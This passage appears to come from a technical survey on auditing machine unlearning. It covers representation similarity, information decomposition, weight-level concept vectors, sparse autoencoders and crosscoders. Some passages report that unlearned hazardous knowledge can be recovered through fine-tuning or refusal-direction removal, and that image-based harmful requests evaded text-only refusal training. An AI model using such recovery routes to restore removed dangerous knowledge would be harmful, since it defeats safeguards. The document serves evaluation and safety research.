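Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026), in *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, found that the methods with the best output scores need not approach the retain-only model internally, which suggests that good unlearning doesn't require an internal match. They removed 3,000 images from CIFAR-100 models and scored each result by how closely its accuracy on forgotten, retained and new images matched a retain-only model's, with 1 as a perfect match. A version of NegGrad+ that treats strongly memorised images separately scored 0.931 on one transformer and 0.975 on another, compared with 0.619 and 0.670 for the original models.

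The early layers of all the models were very similar, and the differences were largest in the last blocks. Internally, the unlearned models were not necessarily more similar to the retain-only model than the original was. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an unlearned model can succeed by a different internal route, but they define success as matching outputs, so the result doesn't rule out residual knowledge. The original was also already close to the retain-only model, since both started from the same pretrained weights and their training data differed by only 6% of the images.

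The second case is LLaVA-1.5, which takes both text and images. Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, trained it on text alone to refuse harmful requests. Harmful requests made through images then succeeded 1% of the time, down from 86%. CKA on harmful images, corrected for small samples, was 0.95, so the hidden states had hardly changed. Balaji and colleagues suggest that text and images share a decision boundary near the output, and that training moved this boundary but not the hidden states.

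Lower CKA went with a larger change in behaviour in the other five tested combinations of model and training data, but the LLaVA result shows that an auditor can't rely on this relationship. Refusal may depend on a direction that carries little of the variance, like the birthplace in the two-number example. Comparing the models one sparse feature at a time keeps the largest directions from obscuring the rest.

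### Splitting the information into parts

CKA has no notion of a target, so it can't say whether the surviving similarity concerns the forget set. Goel and colleagues start from the target instead. Their variable $Y$ is 1 if a text belongs to the forget set and 0 otherwise, and $B$ and $U$ are the hidden states that the original ("base") and unlearned models compute for that text. Partial information decomposition divides what the two states together reveal about $Y$ into four parts:

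- **Unique information in $B$** is present only in the original's state. Goel and colleagues call it unlearned knowledge.
- **Unique information in $U$** is present only in the unlearned model's state.
- **Redundant information** can be read from either state. They call it residual knowledge.
- **Synergistic information** appears only when someone has both states.

Synergy is the least intuitive part. Suppose $B$ is a uniformly random bit, and unlearning flips it for forget-set texts and leaves it unchanged for others. Comparing the bits from before and after unlearning shows with certainty whether a text is in the forget set, although neither bit alone gives any information about this.

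The parts have to add up to ordinary mutual information:

$$I(Y;B)=\text{unique}_B+\text{redundant},\qquad I(Y;U)=\text{unique}_U+\text{redundant}.$$

These equations determine the parts only after someone defines one of them. Goel and colleagues define the redundant part using two logistic-regression probes, one on each model's final-layer states. They train the probes to predict $Y$ while penalising disagreement between the two probes' predictions. The redundant information is the entropy of $Y$ minus the probes' average cross-entropy. For example, if half the texts are from the forget set, the entropy is 1 bit. If both probes always give the right label a probability of 0.85, their average cross-entropy is 0.23 bits, so the redundant information is 0.77 bits.

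The table gives their results on TOFU in bits. The sums are not in their paper.

| Method | Unlearned, Llama | Residual, Llama | Sum, Llama | Sum, Gemma | Sum, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| GradDiff | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

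The residual was 0.002 bits for a Llama model trained only on the retain set. If we take the measurements at face value, gradient ascent leaves about two thirds of the information and RMU leaves about a tenth.

Goel and colleagues compared residual knowledge with the success rates of two recovery techniques, fine-tuning the unlearned model on a few harmless examples and removing a refusal direction from its hidden states as it runs. The reported correlations for fine-tuning were 0.60 on Llama, 0.65 on Gemma and 0.71 on Qwen. For removing the refusal direction, they were 0.45, 0.56 and 0.51. A membership test based on output probabilities gave lower correlations in every case, between 0.24 and 0.51. A correlation of 0.60 accounts for only 36% of the variance, so residual knowledge is a useful warning sign but doesn't reliably predict recovery for any one model. The data points also come from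 only five unlearning methods, and models unlearned with the same method are likely to behave alike.

### Why the bits do not add up

Unlearned and residual knowledge add up to $I(Y;B)$, by the first equation above. Unlearning doesn't change the original model or the texts, which determine $I(Y;B)$, so the sum should be the same in every row for Llama. However, the sums range from 0.63 to 0.89.

An inaccurate estimate of redundancy can't cause this by itself. Goel and colleagues say they derive the unique part from the equations once they know the redundant part, so an error that raised one would lower the other by the same amount and leave the sum unchanged. Either the estimate of $I(Y;B)$ changed from one method to the next, or the unique part came from some other calculation.

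Random variation between training runs is an unlikely explanation. Goel and colleagues report eight sets of results, covering two benchmarks and several model sizes. In seven, the sum never falls from one row of the table to the next. In the eighth, it falls once, by 0.01 bits. RMU has the highest sum in all eight. Some part of the procedure evidently depends on the unlearning method.

The individual figures are therefore uncertain by up to about a quarter of a bit. If the original Llama holds 0.63 bits, RMU can't have removed 0.81. If it holds 0.89, then gradient ascent either left 0.67 bits instead of 0.41 or removed 0.48 instead of 0.22. GradDiff and NPO differ by only 0.06 bits in residual knowledge. The ranking of the methods is more reliable, because both columns give the same order if the total is the same for every method.

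Goel and colleagues argue that the estimator is a lower bound, so a high residual score is a sure sign of incomplete unlearning. The bound holds only if they compute the cross-entropy on texts that the probes were not trained on. It also applies to any information about $Y$, whatever its source. Redundancy requires the two probes to agree, but they can agree for different reasons. The original model's probe might use a trace of memorisation, while the unlearned model's probe uses a mark that unlearning left on its representations of the same texts. The method would count this agreement as residual knowledge.

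In their worked examples, Goel and colleagues contrast forgotten authors with retained ones, although the original model trained on both. If the measurements use the same contrast, a probe on the original could tell the two groups apart only by names or wording. A retain-only model encodes those too, so its residual should be high instead of 0.002. Repeating the measurement with holdout texts, and publishing $I(Y;B)$ separately for each run, would clear up much of this discrepancy.

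The two probes have another use, which is to find the individual texts that unlearning missed. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of "forget set" from the original's and the unlearned model's probes, Goel and colleagues compute

$$\text{risk}=\tfrac12(p_1+p_2)\,(1-|p_1-p_2|).$$

A question about one forgotten author, with probabilities of 0.92 and 0.85, gets a risk of 0.82. Another, with 0.95 and 0.17, gets 0.12. The proposed filter would have a deployed model refuse questions with a high risk. Computing $p_1$ for a new question requires running the original model. This isn't a problem for a one-time audit, but whoever operates the filter has to keep the original model, which still contains the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

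### Stored values in the weights

Hidden states depend on the prompt, and a fact that no test prompt triggers won't appear in them. The weights don't have this limitation. In each layer, the MLP takes a hidden state $x$ and computes

$$m=f(W_K x),\qquad \text{output}=\sum_i m_i v_i .$$

Each row of $W_K$ is a pattern to match, and $f$ is a nonlinear function. The coefficient $m_i$ measures how strongly pattern $i$ is present and weights the value vector $v_i$.

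A value vector has the same length as a hidden state, so an auditor can apply the logit lens to it, multiplying it by the unembedding to see which words' scores it raises. For instance, a vector might raise the score of "Hogwarts" by 4.1 and "wand" by 3.8 per unit of its coefficient, and barely change the scores of most other words. With a coefficient of 2, it adds 8.2 to the score of "Hogwarts". If unlearning reduces the coefficient to 0.1, it adds only 0.41 and the model stops mentioning Hogwarts, but the vector itself is unchanged. Any prompt or later fine-tuning that raises the coefficient would bring the word back.

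Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) used such projections in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* to find concept vectors, which are value vectors that promote words clearly belonging to one concept. Their benchmark, ConceptVectors, covers hundreds of concepts in two open models. They report that existing unlearning methods barely change these vectors and mostly suppress their use. Directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts.

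The ablation is stronger evidence than the unchanged vectors, because it shows that the vectors affect what the model can answer. A vector that favours Harry Potter vocabulary doesn't specify who Harry's best friends are, and such facts may depend on attention or on many vectors with no recognisable theme. Llama-2-7B has about 350,000 value vectors, so small changes to many of them could add up without altering any concept vector much. The projection, like the logit lens, is also less reliable in early layers, where the unembedding may not decode the vectors correctly.

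The restoration experiments by Hong and colleagues in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning* support the same finding. They took ten well-known concepts per model from a 2024 version of ConceptVectors, unlearned them with DPO or GradDiff, and then restored one kind of component at a time. Their recovery score is the fraction of the error in next-token scores that restoration removes, so if the error falls from 4 to 0.8, the score is $1-0.8/4=0.8$.

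Restoring the value vectors produced almost no recovery. Restoring the MLP coefficients in just the last two or three layers raised recovery to 0.8 or more. Restoring attention outputs alone raised it above 0.3, and a follow-up experiment indicated that part of this effect passed through the same late coefficients. Hong and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning suppresses an answer mainly by lowering coefficients near the end of the network, possibly because that is the quickest way to reduce the loss.

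Together with the intact concept vectors, this is good evidence that the methods change access to the knowledge more than its storage. But it doesn't identify which weights changed. A coefficient depends on both $W_K$ and the incoming hidden state, so an edit many layers earlier can lower a late coefficient. The restored coefficients can also carry the original model's answer. An auditor can avoid both problems by copying weights instead of activations. If copying the original's $W_K$ for the last three layers into the unlearned model restores the answers, then the edit is in those weights. Copying the unlearned model's $W_K$ for the same layers into the original tests whether that edit is enough to suppress the answers.

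Changes in late coefficients also affect answers outside the target concept. Hong and colleagues compared each model's answers before and after unlearning and found that answers to unrelated questions changed along with answers about the forgotten concept. A comparison of weights or hidden states will include this side effect along with any forgetting.

### A difference proves an intervention

Any fine-tuning changes a model, so finding a difference shows that someone intervened. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) found that unlearning leaves persistent fingerprints in a model's behaviour and internal representations, and that a classifier can use them to tell an unlearned model from an untouched one. With prompts related to the forget set, they report an accuracy of over 90% for every model size they tested. Large unlearned models remained easy to detect even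 with unrelated prompts.

Such a classifier would work equally well whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed. It might rely on refusals, incoherent answers, or RMU's displaced hidden states, none of which depends on whether the model retains the knowledge. A retain-only model wouldn't have these fingerprints because it never underwent unlearning. They are therefore evidence that the unlearned model differs from that ideal, but not that it has residual knowledge.

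The fingerprint can itself harm privacy. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak and colleagues (2025) tested four unlearning methods on 258 models and identified forget-set examples with up to 99% accuracy. A person who asks a company to delete their record may thus become easier to single out, even if the model retains only the fact that it once held information about them.

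An auditor can run a sham unlearning to find out how much of a measured change comes from the procedure alone. On TOFU, the auditor generates new fictional authors whom the original model has never seen, then applies the same method with the same settings to make the model "forget" them. The model has no knowledge of these authors to remove, so any change in CKA, PCA distance or coefficients is a side effect. If the real unlearning produces a change of the same size, the comparison provides no evidence that the unlearning removed anything.

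Finding no difference supports a firmer conclusion. RMU leaves the early layers unchanged, for example, so a probe can still read any forget-set fact there that it could read before. A CKA of exactly 1 gives a similar guarantee for linear probes on the tested texts, because the two models' states can then differ only by a rotation, a uniform rescaling and a shared shift. The guarantee no longer holds at a CKA of 0.99995, as the example of the missing birthplaces shows.

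## Checking sparse autoencoder features after unlearning

CKA can overlook directions that account for little of the variance in the hidden states. A sparse autoencoder breaks a hidden state into thousands of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these directions respond to a recognisable subject, so an auditor can find the ones relevant to the forget set and check whether they still activate after unlearning.

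### How a sparse autoencoder works

Models seem to represent more concepts than their hidden states have dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so a single coordinate rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the hidden state $h$ as a much longer list of numbers, $a$, nearly all of them zero. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, write it as

$$a=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b_{\text{dec}} .$$

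The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ computes one number per feature, and $\sigma$ sets the negative ones to zero. A feature fires when its number is positive. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds one direction per feature, and these directions form the dictionary. Training minimises

$$\lVert\hat h-h\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert a\rVert_1 ,$$

where the first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second pushes most of the numbers in $a$ to zero. A common alternative, TopK, keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero.

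A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs the hidden state exactly. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) writes the hidden state as the sum of its active features, a constant and an error term for the part the features don't describe. The usual measure of this error is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average squared length of the error divided by the variance of the hidden states.

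Sparse autoencoder features have no labels after training, so researchers label each one by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly, or by having a language model summarise those texts. These labels can be wrong. For example, Ashuach and colleagues found a feature labelled as flower-related that also fired on text about viral replication.

### Firing rates before and after

The audit has five steps:

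1. Take a dictionary trained on the original model's hidden states at one layer.
2. Run the original model on forget-set and retain-set text, and record how often each feature fires on each.
3. Discard features that fire too often on retain-set text, and keep those among the rest that fire most on forget-set text.
4. Run the unlearned model on forget-set text that played no part in the selection, and encode its hidden states with the same dictionary. Compare the firing rates with the original model's on the same text.
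5. Repeat step 4 for the retain-only model, and for random features that fired about as often in the original.

For example, a model has learned through fine-tuning about an invented island whose people live by pearl diving and whose volcano erupted in 1902. The questions in the forget set name the island but never mention pearls or eruptions. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each feature fires at the last token.

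| Feature responds to | Original, retain set | Original, forget set | Unlearned, forget set | Retain-only, forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearls and diving | 0.2 | 40 | 35 | 5 |
| Volcanic eruptions | 0.1 | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| Islands | 0.4 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Question marks | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |

A 1% limit on retain-set firing excludes the question-mark feature. The island feature passes selection but fires just as often in the retain-only model, because it responds to the prompt. After unlearning, the pearl feature keeps $(35-5)/(40-5)$, or 86%, of the gap in firing rate between the original and retain-only models, while the eruption feature keeps $(3-2)/(30-2)$, or 4%. If the questions had mentioned pearls, the pearl feature would have fired in any model that could process them.

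The choice of retain text determines which features pass. *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) compared hazardous biology papers with general Wikipedia text, using a limit such as 1%, so features for ordinary biology could also pass. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) compared the hazardous papers with harmless biology papers, using a limit such as 0.01%, which leaves features closer to the hazardous material.

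How often a feature fires also depends on what counts as firing. Khoriaty and colleagues found that activations were rarely exactly zero, so they raised the threshold slightly above zero. This is surprising because the dictionary is designed to keep most features at zero. An auditor who sees the same pattern should check that the code applies the dictionary's own sparsity rule. Recording average activation also helps, since a feature can fire as often as before but at a tenth of the strength.

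### Silencing a feature may leave the answer intact

The audit assumes that a model needs the chosen features to give the forgotten answers. Farrell and colleagues tested this on a feature of Gemma-2B-it that fires on text about natural selection and adaptation. On one question about antibiotic resistance in bats, the feature fired mainly on the correct option. When they set its activation to zero wherever it fired, the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 0.99. The model switched to a wrong answer, with equal confidence, only when they clamped the activation to about −18. An unlearning method that only zeroed this feature would therefore pass the audit even though the model could still answer the question correctly.

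Clamping several features to negative values lowered accuracy on many hazardous questions, but it had larger side effects on unrelated multiple-choice questions than RMU did. It is also unclear whether the features held the relevant knowledge or only detected the topic. Farrell and colleagues tried clamping a random feature instead whenever a biology feature fired. This worked much less well on Gemma-2-2B-it but just as well on Gemma-2B-it, where any large disturbance triggered by biology text was apparently enough to lower accuracy.

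One of Khoriaty and colleagues' methods also uses the biology features only as a trigger. When any of them fires, the method clamps a single feature associated with refusals. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 58.6% to 27.2%, close to guessing, and accuracy on four unrelated subjects fell from 57.1% to 53.5%. RMU lowered accuracy on the biology questions to 31.5%, with no loss on the other subjects.

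Clamping is still useful to an auditor as a positive control. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, adopted Farrell and colleagues' procedure and scores each autoencoder by how far clamping can reduce WMDP accuracy while keeping accuracy on general questions above 99% of its original level. If clamping the chosen features in the original model doesn't affect its answers on the forget set, finding those features inactive after unlearning is only weak evidence that the knowledge was removed.

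### Chosen features against random ones

Suppressing random directions can also make a model fail a test. Seo and Kim (2026), in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, which writes by gradually filling in masked text instead of adding one token at a time. At each of three layers, they chose the 64 features whose average squared activation was highest on cybersecurity text relative to general text. They then trained the model to shrink its hidden states along those features' directions while preserving its answers to general questions. One control used 64 random features from the same dictionary, and another used 64 random directions.

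| Directions suppressed | WMDP cybersecurity accuracy | General knowledge accuracy (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 64.6% |
| Random directions | 32.4% | 62.2% |
| Random features | 30.2% | 61.7% |
| Chosen features | 26.8% | 60.3% |

Suppressing random directions produced two thirds of the drop in cybersecurity accuracy. Suppressing the chosen features lowered it by another 5.5 points (95% interval 3.1 to 7.9), but also lowered general-knowledge accuracy by 1.9 points more than random directions did. With suppression an eighth as strong and a different training schedule, the chosen features no longer had an advantage. Cybersecurity accuracy averaged 41.2% for chosen features and 41.1% for random directions over three seeds.

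The stronger suppression had also nearly stopped the model from answering. On 100 cybersecurity prompts, the model gave 91 empty responses with the chosen features suppressed and 90 with random directions suppressed. With the chosen features suppressed, the median total probability of the letters A to D fell from 98% to 0.22%, so the accuracy score was based on the relative probabilities of four letters that the model would hardly ever have produced.

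Seo and Kim don't report how often the features fired after training, but one of their runs comes close to a before-and-after audit. On development text about cybersecurity, the average squared length of the hidden states along the chosen directions fell by 86%, from 473 to 65. Accuracy fell only from 43.0% to 38.2%, so the model kept 73% of its advantage over random guessing. An auditor who looked only at those directions would have greatly overestimated how much the model had forgotten.

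Their resampling results also show that feature selection can be unstable. When they drew two samples from the same 48 texts per corpus, the two lists of 64 features shared only about 43. Lists from an early and a late stage of writing shared only 16 to 27. An auditor should therefore select features at the same token position the audit will read, and repeat the selection on several samples.

### Turning the features back on

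Another test restores the features and checks whether the behaviour returns. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied it to image classifiers that started from a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. They chose 20 features for birds in CIFAR-10 and 40 for gas pumps in ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Removing these features from the original model cut accuracy on the corresponding class by 83 to 99 points and barely affected other classes.

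To restore feature $j$ in an unlearned model, they ran the original model on the same image and set

$$\hat a_j=a_j^{\text{unl}}+\alpha\,(a_j^{\text{orig}}-a_j^{\text{unl}}),\qquad \alpha=10 .$$

They then decoded the result and passed it through the unlearned model's remaining layers. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten class after restoration at three layers. Before restoration, all of these models scored 0%.

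| Method | Birds, layer 8 | Birds, layer 9 | Birds, layer 10 | Gas pumps, layer 8 | Gas pumps, layer 9 | Gas pumps, layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the class | 95.7% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 43.4% | 84.8% | 99.0% |
| Random-label | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.3% | 82.8% | 99.8% |
| SalUn | 63.3% | 72.8% | 96.3% | 33.2% | 97.1% | 100% |
| EU-K | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Jang and colleagues conclude that most of the 12 methods they tested only suppress the class. They attribute the high scores after retraining to features left over from pretraining. Such features probably exist, since *UnAct* (2026) reports that linear probes separated the forgotten class from the rest with an AUC of at least 0.96 even in retrained networks.

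The restoration test can't establish this, though, because it takes the feature values from the original model, which recognises the class. Setting $\alpha$ to 10 also overshoots the original values. A feature with a value of 3 in the original model and 1 in the unlearned model is restored to $1+10\times(3-1)=21$. The retrained network had no images labelled as birds to teach it which features should lead to that output. It may output "bird" because the inflated values make the other nine classes less likely.

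Random-label shows little sign of residual knowledge in this test compared with retraining, and it restores far less of the gas-pump class at layer 8. The zeros for EU-K are also ambiguous. Jang and colleagues count them as deletion, but EU-K resets and retrains some layers. If those layers come after the layer where features are restored, the features may be intact while the retrained layers can't use them. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 and restoring random features by the same factor would make the test more informative.

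### Narrow facts in a broad dictionary

A dictionary is more likely to have a feature for virology than for one invented author. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, trace this to the training objective. If a hidden state is a sum of uncorrelated concepts, the reconstruction loss is

$$\sum_j E_j\,(1-C_j),$$

where $E_j$ is the average squared size of concept $j$ and $C_j$ is the fraction of it that the dictionary captures. If a general concept has a size of 1,000 and a particular author has a size of 3, capturing 1% more of the general concept reduces the loss by 10, while capturing the author completely reduces it by only 3.

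In one layer of a Qwen model fine-tuned on TOFU, researchers removed the background-text directions from the forget-set states. They found 329 times as much energy in the three main directions of background text as in the three main directions of what remained. The removal accounts for part of this gap, but they report a far smaller gap for a random split of the same data.

Zehavi and colleagues' method, SCALPEL, changes how the sparse autoencoder is trained. It rewrites each author's facts in many forms and rewards features that activate similarly on all the versions but little on retained authors and Wikipedia text. The selectivity score divides a feature's average activation on one author by its average on background text. For the five most selective features per author, the mean score was about 1.9 with a standard sparse autoencoder and 24.5 with SCALPEL. On three small models, subtracting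 the selected features whenever they activated was competitive with RMU and GradDiff in balancing forgetting against retained ability. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged, and Zehavi and colleagues do not claim to have deleted anything from them.

Such a dictionary could make audits more precise, but its training rewards capturing anything the versions of one author's facts share, including the author's name. As with topic probes, the auditor should check that a selected feature doesn't fire just as often in the retain-only model.

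### When the dictionary no longer fits

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies a frozen dictionary to models during fine-tuning, because any change in the features must then come from the model. But such a change doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost information. Suppose the pearl feature fires when the first number of the hidden state exceeds 1. In the original model, that number is 3 on questions about pearls and 0 on other questions about the island. If unlearning subtracts 2.5 from both, the values become 0.5 and −2.5. The feature no longer fires, but the values are still 3 apart, so a linear probe can still separate the two kinds of question perfectly.

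RMU's displacement of hidden states could easily have this effect. The auditor should first compute **reconstruction error on the unlearned model**, separately for forget-set and retain-set text. If the error rises sharply on forget-set text, a feature's failure to activate is not evidence that the knowledge was removed. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), a dictionary from the pretrained image-and-text model effectively collapsed after ordinary fine-tuning. Another version, trained to stay close to the pretrained model, had a CKA of 1.0 with it but a feature overlap of only 0.67.

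A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the features are still reliable. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied a public dictionary to a Gemma 3 model after removing half of its weights. The unexplained variance rose from 1.1% to 7.7%, so the dictionary still explained most of the variance, but the average number of active features fell from 11.4 to 4.5.

**Retraining the dictionary** on the unlearned model's hidden states is the next check. Starting from the original dictionary keeps the features roughly comparable, whereas one trained from scratch may divide the same information differently. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, tested dictionary retraining on models that had been trained for five rounds on text from their predecessors. The original dictionary fitted these models progressively worse than it fitted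 matched models trained on real text, and training the dictionary further removed most of that gap.

Better reconstruction did not always restore the individual features. In Pythia-160M, probes that used only the best one, two or five features still did worse than in the matched models, while probes that used all the features did about as well. Gupte and colleagues use a linear autoencoder to explain how this can happen. If two features have values of 2 and 0, rotating their directions by 45 degrees gives two features with values of about 1.4 each. The reconstruction is identical, but information that was in one feature is now split between two.

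### Facts that the chosen features miss

Even in the original model, a concept may be spread over many features, each firing too rarely to be selected, or it may be in the reconstruction error. Gupte and colleagues cite earlier work that found structure in that error. An auditor can check for both problems by training the same probe on four inputs: the chosen features, all the features, the error vector and the full hidden state.

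Suppose guessing would score 50%, and a probe on an unlearned model scores 55% on the chosen features, 58% on all the features, 79% on the reconstruction error and 80% on the hidden state. The dictionary has then failed to capture most of the information, and checking only its features would wrongly suggest that the knowledge was gone. A high score on all the features but not on the chosen ones would suggest that the concept is split over many features. These probes need the usual null controls and a comparison with the retain-only model.

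A feature can also stop firing because the model is about to give a different kind of answer. After RMU, the Gemma-2B-it model of Farrell and colleagues chose option A on 62% of questions, up from 25%. A feature that fires before a biology answer may not fire before "A", a refusal or an empty output, even if the facts remain. The auditor should therefore give both models identical text instead of letting each generate its own, and test open questions as well as multiple choice. Supplying the start of the answer, as Lee, Kim and Jo did for the Unlearning Depth Score, prevents the model from refusing.

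### One dictionary for both models

A crosscoder fits one dictionary to both models. It encodes their hidden states for the same token as a single sparse list of features, then reconstructs each state with a separate decoder. Each feature therefore has separate directions in the original and unlearned models, so it can represent a concept whose direction has changed.

The two models share one list of activations, so a crosscoder gives no separate firing rates before and after unlearning. The usual evidence is the relative decoder norm,

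$$\frac{\lVert d^{\text{orig}}\rVert}{\lVert d^{\text{orig}}\rVert+\lVert d^{\text{unl}}\rVert},$$

where $d^{\text{orig}}$ and $d^{\text{unl}}$ are the feature's two directions. If the pearl feature's directions have lengths of 1 and 0.9, the norm is 0.53, so the models share the feature. If the eruption feature's have lengths of 1 and 0.05, the norm is 0.95, so the feature belongs almost entirely to the original.

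Few studies have tried shared dictionaries on unlearned models. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, trained crosscoders on three language models and their RMU-unlearned versions, using about 200 million tokens of general text. They used a language model to name the features that had changed, then compared the names with the subjects in which the unlearned model had become worse. They report 92% to 98% accuracy, compared with 47% for random guesses. The experiment tests whether the method can predict side effects, not whether the forgotten facts remain. The reconstructions explained over 95% of the variance, which shows that a crosscoder can fit an RMU model on general text, though not necessarily on the forget-set text whose activations RMU displaces.

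The method has a bias that needs correcting because it can make unlearning seem less complete than it was. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) explains that training favours features that help reconstruct both models, so a feature exclusive to the original may look shared. The sparsity rule can also cause errors. Kassem and colleagues used BatchTopK because the standard penalty has known problems. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes BatchTopK as keeping the strongest activations across a whole batch of inputs instead of a fixed number for each input.

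On TOFU, an auditor could measure the bias by training a second crosscoder on the original and retain-only models, with forget-set text mixed into the training data for both crosscoders. Features that look shared in the second crosscoder can't count as residual knowledge in the unlearned model, because the retain-only model never learned the facts. A third crosscoder, trained on the unlearned and retain-only models, could find differences that the original's dictionary would miss. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) proves for a simple network that retraining after deleting even a tiny part of the data can produce features that the original network lacks. In that case, silencing old features would not make an unlearned model match the retrained one.

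## Testing whether the model can use what a probe decodes

Suppose a probe reads a forgotten author's birthplace from the unlearned model's hidden states, and the score survives every control the auditor can run. The model still doesn't name the city when someone asks. At least three explanations fit:

- **Inference.** The model has lost the fact but can work it out from other things it knows.
- **Unread information.** The fact is in the hidden state, but no later layer reads it.
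- **Dormant knowledge.** The fact is in the hidden state, and the model would use it with a different prompt, different settings or slightly different weights.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | A model that has only the supporting facts gets a similar score | The score stays high on facts that nothing else implies |
| Unread information | Erasing the fact from the hidden state changes no output under any condition tried | Erasing it changes outputs more than erasing random directions does |
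| Dormant knowledge | Some condition brings the answer out more often than it does in a retain-only model | The answer stays away under every condition tried |

### Facts the model can work out

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) counts a fact as deeply unlearned only if it can't be deduced from the facts the model keeps. Most methods target one fact and leave the ones that imply it. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Forget? Evaluating Unlearning with Knowledge Correlation and Confidence Awareness* (2025), unlearning raised a model's uncertainty, measured as entropy, from 0.411 to 1.205 on the claim that Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model stayed more certain of two claims that together imply it: that Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Office Properties (0.726) and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place (0.361).

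Some inferences only make the right answer more likely. In another example, unlearning had apparently removed the fact that Bridgewater Township is in Somerset County, New Jersey, but not the fact that neighbouring Bernardsville is. The second fact doesn't prove the first, since neighbouring towns can lie in different counties, but a probe can score above chance if such guesses are right more than half the time.

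An inferred answer is residual knowledge if the facts supporting it came from the forget set, because unlearning should have removed those facts too. If they came from the retain set, a model trained only on that set could draw the same conclusion, so the answer doesn't show that unlearning failed. On TOFU, an auditor should therefore report separate scores for facts that are hard to infer from others, such as a parent's profession.

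A probe can also succeed because of the model's general abilities, as Gao and colleagues showed by probing image classifiers trained only on the retained data. Yong and colleagues ran a similar test, in which a linear probe recognised 45.1% of the images in a CIFAR-10 class that the network had never trained on.

If no retain-only model exists, another model's hidden states can partly replace it. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests whether a probe predicts a model's correctness better from its own hidden states than from another model's. Overlap in the questions the two models answer correctly can hide a real difference, so the paper also compares them separately on questions where they disagree. On those questions, the model's own states were better predictors for factual questions but not for mathematical reasoning. An auditor could similarly restrict a probe to forget-set facts that an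 outside model gets wrong.

### Information for a particular reader

Separating unread information from dormant knowledge requires a definition of information that depends on who is reading. Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited skill. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that by this measure an encrypted message tells an enemy everything about the sender's plans, since unlimited computation would break the code. They restrict the reader to a family $\mathcal V$ of predictors and define

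$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\bigl[-\log f[X](Y)\bigr],\qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ assigns to the correct value $Y$ given $X$, and $\varnothing$ means that $f$ receives no input. The usable information $I_{\mathcal V}$ is how much $X$ improves the best prediction available within the family $\mathcal V$. Every family must contain predictors that ignore $X$, so this improvement cannot be negative. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

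Processing can increase usable information even though it can never increase mutual information. In the two-genre example from the discussion of multiple-choice probes, the hidden state held the genre and the order of the options as two separate numbers, and the correct letter depended on whether their signs matched. Linear readers get zero bits about the letter from this state, while readers that can multiply the two numbers get one bit. If a later layer multiplies them and writes the product into the residual stream, linear readers gain that bit too.

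In an audit, a probe and the model's own later layers can extract different amounts of information from the same internal state. Suppose half the authors the model was meant to forget were born in Lisbon and half in Oslo, so that without other clues, the uncertainty about each author's birthplace is one bit. A linear probe on layer 20 gives the right city a probability of 0.9 for every author, which leaves 0.15 bits of uncertainty, so the state holds at least 0.85 usable bits for the probe. On a given prompt, the unlearned model gives the two cities equal probability for every author, so the same state holds zero usable bits for the model's later layers on that prompt.

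A probe can read directions that the rest of the model ignores, so its success doesn't show that the model can use the information. The later layers are fixed, but they can perform computations that a linear probe can't, such as turning the representation of Ana Duarte into "Lisbon". The model may therefore be able to use the information even when a linear probe performs at chance.

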